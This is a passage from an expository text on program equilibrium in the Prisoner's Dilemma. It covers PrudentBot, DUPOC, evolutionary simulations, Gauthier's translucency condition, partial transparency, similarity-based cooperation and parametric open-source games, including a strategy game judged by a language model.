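PrudentBots can prevent this. Like DefectBot, PrudentBot gets 4 from CooperateBot, but it also gets 3 from FairBots and other PrudentBots, while DefectBot gets 1 from them. So when CooperateBots become common, PrudentBot usually scores higher than DefectBot, and it reduces the number of CooperateBots without replacing them with defectors.

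The model's author simulated this with all four programs, letting each one's share grow in proportion to its payoff. For small ε and almost all starting mixes, the population moved in a large cycle. Most of the time, nearly all the programs were FairBots. Eventually CooperateBots became common enough for PrudentBots to grow by exploiting them, and FairBots then replaced the PrudentBots. DefectBots stayed at a very small share. The good equilibrium was unstable, and a population that started close to it slowly spiralled away.

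In a second simulation, newcomers arrived one at a time and permanently took whichever program did best against the existing population. No newcomer chose DefectBot unless the population started with very few FairBots and PrudentBots.

These simulations are the best support for Danielson's argument, because PrudentBots profit from CooperateBots and also keep defectors out. But the profit is temporary, and on average PrudentBot's author does no better than anybody else in the good equilibrium. PrudentBots also can't spread in a population where nearly everybody defects, because a few newcomers meet each other too rarely to make up for the payoff they lose by reasoning. Universal defection is therefore stable.

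### Evolution in a library of programs

Duclaux and colleagues simulated a larger set of programs and did not reduce payoffs for reasoning. The eight programs were CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD, TitForTatBot, OBot, DBot and EBot. EBot first runs its opponent against DefectBot, and defects if the opponent cooperates. Otherwise, EBot cooperates if the opponent cooperates with at least one of CooperateBot and MirrorBot. They started from 1,000 random mixes of the eight programs and applied replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which a program's share grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less.

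All 1,000 populations ended in full mutual cooperation. These were the surviving programs:

| Programs left at the end | Populations |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot, DUPOC and TitForTatBot | 955 |
| DUPOC and TitForTatBot | 30 |
| DUPOC alone | 8 |
| CooperateBot and DUPOC | 7 |

CooperateBot survived in 962 populations. DUPOC survived in all of them, with a final share of at least 15%. The three programs that defect against CooperateBot (DefectBot, DBot and EBot) always died out.

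This is weaker evidence than it looks that exploiting CooperateBot doesn't pay, because the three exploiters are poor representatives of PrudentBot. DefectBot cooperates with nobody, and DBot and EBot are both exploitable. EBot is the closest to PrudentBot, because it defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with copies of itself. But TitForTatBot, OBot and DUPOC defect against EBot while it cooperates with them. The library has no unexploitable program that scores 4 points against CooperateBot and still cooperates with other programs.

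None of the larger libraries includes PrudentBot either. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the simulation with three other sets of programs:

- **Seven programs.** They removed CUPOD, and every population still reached full cooperation.
- **Ten programs.** They added CupodTrollBot and a counterpart, DupocTrollBot, which defects only if it can prove that its opponent is DUPOC. The share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%.
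- **Twelve programs.** They also added CIMCIC and its mirror image, DIMDID, which defects if it can prove that its own defection implies its opponent's. Every population reached full cooperation again, and CIMCIC survived next to DUPOC in all of them.

In the ten-program library, DupocTrollBot is an example of a careless cooperator helping defectors. It cooperates with DefectBot and defects against DUPOC, so DefectBot gets 4 from it and DUPOC gets 1. In 23 of the 1,000 populations, everybody was still defecting at the end of a very long simulation. DupocTrollBot caused this, but it punishes DUPOC, which CooperateBot doesn't do.

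Duclaux and colleagues worked out how PrudentBot would play against each program, which is enough to estimate how it would do in the populations that survived. The estimate depends on whether a program with a limited search can prove that another program's search fails. They assumed in their main simulations that it can't.

Under that assumption, PrudentBot can't establish that DUPOC defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot and DUPOC defect against each other. PrudentBot also defects against TitForTatBot and copies of itself. In a population of CooperateBots, DUPOCs and TitForTatBots, it would average 1 + 3c, no better than DefectBot. It would earn more than the 3 that the others get only if CooperateBots made up more than two thirds of the population.

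If such proofs do fit, PrudentBot cooperates with DUPOC. It still gets only 1 from TitForTatBot, which defects against any program that defects against CooperateBot. With a share t of TitForTatBots, PrudentBot would average 3 + c − 2t, the formula from the SoftBot example with TitForTatBot as the protector. A newly arrived PrudentBot would gain if there were more than two CooperateBots for every TitForTatBot, and lose if there were fewer. So the survival of CooperateBots in these simulations doesn't show that they would survive PrudentBots.

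Under the favourable assumption, DUPOC also cooperates with DBot and EBot, so programs that exploit CooperateBot lose less. When Duclaux and colleagues reran the eight-program simulation under this assumption, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation and 41 were still defecting at the end.

### Written strategies judged by a language model

Another experiment does include both careful exploiters of unconditional cooperators and a strategy that punishes those exploiters. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces programs with short documents in plain English. The dictator has 60 units and either splits them equally with the recipient or keeps them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and decides which choice the dictator's strategy implies. Every strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself.

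Glass assumes that extra units matter less the more a player already has. Sharing gives each player 3.43 points, while taking gives the dictator 4.11 and the recipient nothing. Two rounds in which a pair swap roles form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one takes, the taker gets 7.54 and the other gets 3.43. A player gains 0.68 by refusing to share and loses 3.43 when the other player refuses, about five times as much, compared with three times under the standard payoffs.

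Nine strategies took part. The third column gives each one's decision about Generous, the strategy that always shares:

| Strategy | Rule | Toward Generous | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | Share if the recipient would share with Mirror | shares | 59.055 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | Take from selfish strategies and from strategies that are generous to them | takes | 59.005 |
| **Chivalry** | Treat the recipient as the recipient would treat someone who always shares | shares | 57.651 |
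| **Conditional cooperator** | Share with strategies that reciprocate and don't extend this to others | takes | 56.298 |
| **Anti-exploiter** | Share with strategies that seem kind or cooperative | shares | 55.621 |
| **Universalizability** | Share if copies of the recipient would share with each other | shares | 55.621 |
| **Intelligence** | Share with strategies whose decisions depend on the recipient in a complex way | takes | 52.864 |
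| **Generous** | Always share | shares | 48.076 |
| **Selfish** | Always take | takes | 40.432 |

The four strategies that take from Generous finished second, fourth, seventh and last. Mirror and Conditional cooperator are the most useful pair to compare because they made the same decisions except about Generous. Conditional cooperator gained 0.68 by taking from Generous but lost 3.43 because Chivalry took from it in response. Its total was therefore 2.76 lower than Mirror's.

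Cooperation coalition nearly made up for the same punishment by exploiting five strategies that Mirror cooperated with, including Chivalry. This earned it 3.38 points, and it finished 0.05 behind Mirror. One more strategy it could exploit would have put it ahead.

The ranking therefore depends on a single entrant. If Chivalry hadn't taken part and the other decisions had stayed the same, Cooperation coalition would have beaten Mirror by 2.71 points and Conditional cooperator would have beaten Mirror by 0.68. If Chivalry had taken part but Generous hadn't, Conditional cooperator would have finished 3.43 points behind Mirror, because Chivalry would still have punished Conditional cooperator for what it would do to Generous.

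Glass also modelled a population in which strategies that earn more become more common. With strong selection, 79.6% of 2,000 random starting populations settled in a state where Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator each made up a third and Generous nearly disappeared. The other 20.4% settled in a state where Mirror and Chivalry coexisted with Generous, Anti-exploiter and Universalizability, and Cooperation coalition nearly disappeared. A population usually reached the second state only if Chivalry started with a clearly larger share than Cooperation coalition.

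The strategies that exploit Generous won about four times in five. But they won by driving Generous out, and they ended up sharing with each other and earning as much as Mirror. Total welfare in the two states differed by 0.3%.

Chivalry's success also depends on how much there is to divide. In the second state, a newly arrived Cooperation coalition can take from four of the five strategies and loses only Chivalry's share. The coalition is kept out only if this loss exceeds its gain from the other four. With Glass's payoffs, this requires more than about 26 units to divide. Only the first state was stable with smaller amounts, or when a moderate number of authors cared about total welfare as well as their own payoff.

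The outcome also depends on the judge. When two copies of Mirror meet, it would be consistent for both to share or for both to take, and the language model chose sharing because Mirror's author seemed to intend it. Two MirrorBots in the program game have no judge to settle this, and they run forever. Glass had two other language models judge the same nine documents, and they agreed with the first on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. They disagreed mostly about which strategies counted as too generous or as reciprocal, and a strategy must classify these correctly to exploit only unconditional cooperators.

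## Cooperation when programs can be read only in part

DUPOC is unexploitable only if the code it reads is the code the other player submitted. Suppose DUPOC receives the code of another DUPOC, but the other player has submitted DefectBot. DUPOC finds a correct proof that the program it read cooperates, so it cooperates and its player gets 0. ε-grounded FairBot would lose in the same way, because it would simulate the wrong program. Its average loss could be far larger than ε.

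Players often know less about each other than the program game assumes. Duclaux and colleagues mention AI models that others can query but not inspect, and agents that know only that they belong to the same company or model family. A program can then only estimate how likely its opponent is to cooperate, and its author has to decide how high that estimate must be before the program cooperates. Raising the threshold protects against more defectors but also makes the program refuse more good partners.

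### Gauthier's condition

Gauthier faces the same problem with people in *Morals by Agreement*. He assumes that they are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. He then works out how accurate these judgments must be for a constrained maximizer to do better than a straightforward one.

His argument carries over to a population of conditional cooperators and DefectBots. Let r be the share of conditional cooperators, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a DefectBot fools one of them. Under the standard payoffs:

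- **A conditional cooperator** averages 1 + 2p against another conditional cooperator, because they get 3 each if they recognise each other and 1 each otherwise. Against a DefectBot it averages 1 − q. Its overall average is 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q.
- **A DefectBot** averages 1 + 3q against a conditional cooperator and gets 1 from another DefectBot. Its overall average is 1 + 3rq.

The conditional cooperator does better if 2rp is greater than 3rq + (1 − r)q. Dividing by 2rq gives the condition

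p/q > 3/2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

In chapter VI, Gauthier states the condition for any payoffs, scaled so that being exploited gives 0 and exploiting gives 1. If mutual defection gives u and mutual cooperation gives v, p/q must exceed (1 − u)/(v − u) + (1 − r)u/(r(v − u)). Dividing the standard payoffs by 4 makes u = 1/4 and v = 3/4 and yields the condition above.

If half the population are conditional cooperators, they must be more than twice as likely to recognise each other as to mistake a DefectBot for a conditional cooperator. The ratio must exceed 6 if a tenth are conditional cooperators, and 51 if one in a hundred are. Rare conditional cooperators must tell programs apart very accurately because they seldom meet each other and almost all their mistakes benefit a defector.

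For example, let p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, so p/q = 3. With r = 0.5, conditional cooperators average 1.75 and DefectBots average 1.45. With r = 0.1, conditional cooperators average 0.91 and DefectBots average 1.09. The two programs earn the same when r = 0.25. If people copy whichever program earns more, conditional cooperators spread when r starts above 0.25 and die out when it starts below 0.25.

When DUPOC can read its opponent's code, it has q = 0, so it beats DefectBot at any population share r above 0, provided it cooperates with its copies. ε-grounded FairBot has p = 1 and q = ε. With ε = 0.01, it does better than DefectBot once it makes up about 0.5% of the population.

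A program that only estimates can lower q by demanding more evidence, but this usually lowers p too. Suppose that r = 0.5 and the conditional cooperators can all use one of two tests:

| Test | p | q | Conditional cooperator's average | DefectBot's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.55 | 1.15 |
| **Lenient** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.75 |

The conditional cooperators earn more with the lenient test, but DefectBots then earn more than the conditional cooperators. If people can switch programs, they will therefore switch to DefectBot until no conditional cooperators are left. A programmer who looks only at the payoffs against today's opponents would wrongly choose the lenient test.

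We can also express the condition in terms of how others respond. A player gains three times as much from the opponent's cooperation as it loses by cooperating. Switching to DefectBot therefore benefits the player unless it reduces others' cooperation by more than a third as much as it reduces the player's own. With p = 0.9, q = 0.3 and r = 0.5, a player who switches cooperates 60 percentage points less often and receives cooperation 30 points less often. Since 30 is more than a third of 60, the player doesn't benefit from switching.

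If a defector looks exactly like a conditional cooperator, p equals q and the condition fails for every r. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose each player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. Then the program game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the ordinary game, as long as players don't choose their programs at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

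### Caution and transparency

Duclaux and colleagues also model the cases between complete knowledge and complete ignorance of an opponent's code. Instead of the code, each program receives a belief, which gives a probability to every program in a fixed library. It adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches its *caution level*. With a caution level of 0.8, for example, it cooperates if its belief gives at least an 80% chance that the opponent is one of those programs.

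In this model, DUPOC tries to prove for each program on its list that the program would cooperate if it knew for certain that it was facing DUPOC. These proofs are as reliable as before, but they no longer protect DUPOC, for two reasons:

- The opponent may not be one of the programs that passed. If DUPOC's belief gives 80% to acceptable programs and 20% to DefectBot, a DUPOC with a caution level of 0.8 cooperates, and it gets 0 if the opponent is DefectBot.
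- The opponent doesn't know for certain that it is facing DUPOC. It acts on a belief of its own, so it may defect even though DUPOC has identified it correctly.

Duclaux and colleagues used the eight programs from their simulations of evolution. DUPOC cooperates with three of them: CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and its own copy. If DUPOC knows nothing about its opponent, it gives each program a probability of one eighth, so it sees a 37.5% chance that the opponent is one of those three. It would then cooperate with every program, including DefectBot, at a caution level of 0.2, and defect against every program, including its own copies, at 0.5.

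Duclaux and colleagues varied how much the programs know by spreading the belief over the true opponent and programs that resemble it. They measured resemblance in two ways. The *behavioural* signal is the number of opponents in the library against which two programs make different moves. The *syntactic* signal is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the length of the code.

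Transparency here is the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. At 0 a program learns nothing, and at 1 it knows exactly which program it faces. A transparency of 0.14 leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among six equally likely programs, and 0.48 leaves about as much as a choice among three.

They tried 101 levels of transparency at each caution level. For every combination they computed all the equilibria and simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread. The table gives the lowest transparency at which they found an equilibrium with full cooperation:

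| Caution level | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Behavioural signal** | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| **Syntactic signal** | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

Full cooperation becomes possible abruptly as transparency rises. With a caution level of 0.8 and the behavioural signal, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation is an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no population that started from a random mix ended there once full cooperation was possible.

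Below the threshold, the populations ended in mutual defection, with three exceptions at low transparency under the behavioural signal. In those three cases, the populations kept cycling among CUPOD, DUPOC, EBot and TitForTatBot, and about a fifth of matches ended in mutual cooperation.

A caution level of 1 requires full transparency. When transparency is below 1, these signals never rule out any program completely, so the belief gives DefectBot a positive probability. A program with a caution level of 1 then defects against everybody, unless it would also accept DefectBot.

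### Why the thresholds fall where they do

The paper's table of matches is enough to work out where two of the behavioural thresholds come from, although the paper doesn't do so. With a caution level of 0.5, the key is whether DUPOC accepts its own copy. At a transparency of 0.14, each additional opponent that two programs treat differently reduces the probability by about a third. When DUPOC faces its copy, its belief is roughly this:

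| Program | Opponents it treats differently from DUPOC | Probability | Does DUPOC accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | 0 | 31% | yes |
| **TitForTatBot** | 2 | 14% | yes |
| **CUPOD** | 2 | 14% | no |
| **OBot** | 2 | 14% | no |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 10% | no |
| **EBot** | 4 | 7% | no |
| **CooperateBot** | 5 | 5% | yes |
| **DBot** | 5 | 5% | no |

The acceptable programs add up to just over 50%, so the two copies cooperate. With slightly less transparency, the total falls below 50% and they defect. Neither player gains by switching from DUPOC to DefectBot, because a DUPOC that faces DefectBot assigns only about 20% to acceptable programs and so defects.

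With a caution level of 0.8, full cooperation begins at a lower transparency than DUPOC needs to accept its copies. At a transparency of 0.48, two TitForTatBots can cooperate fully in equilibrium, but two DUPOCs still defect against each other because each is only about 73% sure that its copy is acceptable.

Surprisingly, TitForTatBot is safer from OBot at a transparency of 0.48 than with perfect information, which lets OBot exploit it. OBot makes the same move as DefectBot against seven of the eight programs, so the two are hard to tell apart when code can be read only in part. When TitForTatBot faces OBot at this transparency, it assigns a probability of about 25% to facing DefectBot, so it isn't sure enough to cooperate.

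Just below the threshold, DUPOC prevents this equilibrium. TitForTatBot accepts DUPOC, but DUPOC is slightly less than 80% sure of TitForTatBot, so it defects, and a player facing TitForTatBot could get 4 by submitting DUPOC. At a transparency of 0.48, DUPOC's total rises just above 80%, so it cooperates and gets 3. As transparency increases further, OBot becomes easier to recognise and can exploit TitForTatBot again, but DUPOC accepts its copies from about 0.58 onward and full cooperation continues.

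These details depend heavily on which eight programs are in the library, and the results also depend on the assumption that a program with a limited search can't prove that another program's search fails. Under the opposite assumption, Duclaux and colleagues still find full cooperation at high transparency. But when caution is high, full cooperation also appears in some ranges at low transparency and then disappears again, and they don't claim a single threshold in that case.

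All programs in a match have the same caution level, so the model doesn't show which level an author should choose. An author can't simply pick a low level to get cooperation at lower transparency, because the programs' belief covers only the library. If somebody submitted a defector designed to resemble DUPOC, the programs would have no way to assign it a probability.

### Cooperating with similar programs

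A program might not need to know which program it faces in order to cooperate, if it knows how similar the two are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which each program sees only one number, which measures how different the two programs are.

In the main example, each player submits a threshold, and their program cooperates if the number it receives is at most that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. Suppose player 1 submits 0.5 and player 2 submits 0.75. The gap is 0.25, so player 1's program cooperates if its random amount is at most 0.25, a 25% chance. Player 2's program cooperates if its random amount is at most 0.5, a 50% chance.

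If both players submit 1, both programs always cooperate, and under the standard payoffs this is an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 lowers the threshold to 0.9:

1. The gap is now 0.1. Player 1's program cooperates if its random amount is at most 0.8, so 80% of the time.
2. Player 2's program cooperates if its random amount is at most 0.9, so 90% of the time.
3. Player 1 saves 0.2 by cooperating less, but loses 0.3 because player 2 cooperates less. The average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9.

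When player 1 lowers the threshold, player 2's cooperation falls by half as much as player 1's, because the test becomes stricter and the gap also widens. The equilibrium holds because it only requires player 2's cooperation to fall by a third as much. Raising the threshold above 1 doesn't help player 1 either, since player 1 would still cooperate every time and player 2 would cooperate less.

Any other threshold above 0 and up to 1 is also an equilibrium if both players submit it. With 0.5, for example, each program cooperates half the time and each player averages 2. If both submit 0 or less, their programs always defect, which is also an equilibrium.

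Similarity-based programs resemble CliqueBot but are less sensitive to small differences. Two CliqueBots with different comments get 1 each, whereas programs with thresholds of 0.9 and 1 average 2.9 and 2.5. A program that always cooperates corresponds to an infinite threshold, so its gap from a program with a threshold of 1 is infinite, and that program defects against it. Similarity-based programs therefore exploit CooperateBot without testing how it treats other programs. They would also defect against conditional cooperators that are too different from them.

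Oesterheld and colleagues show that more noise in the signal doesn't necessarily prevent cooperation. If the noise is twice as large, the players can double their thresholds and get the same outcomes. The shape of the noise distribution matters more. If the noise has no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, no threshold guarantees cooperation, even between copies. Only programs that ignore the signal would always cooperate, and those aren't in equilibrium.

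When programs can be read only in part, how much they can cooperate depends on the payoffs. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and exploiting a cooperator gives 3, with the other payoffs unchanged. With normally distributed noise, each program can then cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium. With the standard payoffs, each can cooperate up to about 96% of the time, which gives each player an average of about 2.9. The limit is higher because the opponent's cooperation is worth more, so a player has more to lose by lowering the threshold.

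The measure of similarity determines which outcomes are possible. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any outcome that gives each player at least as much as the opponent could hold them down to is supported by some measure. A measure with two values is enough: it can be 0 if the players submit one particular pair of programs and 1 otherwise. Each of those two programs punishes its opponent when it sees a 1, so the measure replaces the comparison of source code that CliqueBot uses.

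This makes some odd agreements possible, such as one in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues rule these out for the best equilibria by requiring three things of the similarity measure: it must treat the two players alike, it must never rate another program as more similar than a copy, and a program that looks as different as possible must still be able to play any strategy. Under these conditions, in symmetric games where each player's move adds fixed amounts to the payoffs, such as the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff.

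Cooperation holds in the main example because a player can defect more only by lowering the threshold, and the similarity score reflects the threshold. If a player could write a program that defects but gets the same similarity score as a cooperator, the theorem about indistinguishable programs would apply and cooperation would break down.

### Programs that respond by degrees

A program can also see everything about its opponent but respond to it only weakly. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) describes each program by a number between −5 and 5, which the opponent can read exactly. Each program adds its own number to γ times the opponent's number, and a smooth S-shaped curve turns the sum into a probability of cooperating. A sum of 0 gives 50%, and large positive sums give nearly 100%. The constant γ, called the *coupling*, sets how strongly each program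 responds to the other. If γ is 0, the programs ignore each other.

Todorov and colleagues ask what happens if each player starts near 0 and repeatedly changes their number by a small amount in whichever direction raises their own payoff. When a player raises their number slightly, the opponent's chance of cooperating rises by γ times as much as the player's own. With the standard payoffs, this raises the player's payoff if 3γ is greater than 1. The players therefore move toward cooperation when γ is above one third, the same threshold as in Gauthier's condition, and toward defection when it is below.

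The rule covers only small changes, however, and a player can still gain from a large one. Suppose γ = 0.7 and both players' numbers have reached 5, where both programs cooperate almost every time and each player gets about 3. If player 1 lowers its number to −4.25, its program cooperates about 32% of the time, while player 2's still cooperates about 88% of the time. Player 1's average payoff rises to 3.33. The S-shaped curve is nearly flat at high sums, so player 2's program hardly responds until player 1's number has fallen a long way.

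Todorov and colleagues found the same problem with a coupling of 0.7 and a payoff of 5 for exploiting a cooperator. With a coupling of 1.5, neither player could gain by choosing a value other than 5, so mutual cooperation was an equilibrium. Under the standard payoffs, a coupling of 1 is enough. At that coupling, if player 2 stays at 5, the two programs always cooperate with equal probability, so player 1 can't become more likely to defect without player 2 becoming less likely to cooperate by the same amount.

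In this model the players choose only their numbers, and a fixed formula turns those numbers into moves. If player 1 could also change the formula, player 1 could keep the number 5 and defect every time, and player 2's program would still cooperate. Reading the opponent's number exactly protects a player only if the number determines what the opponent does.
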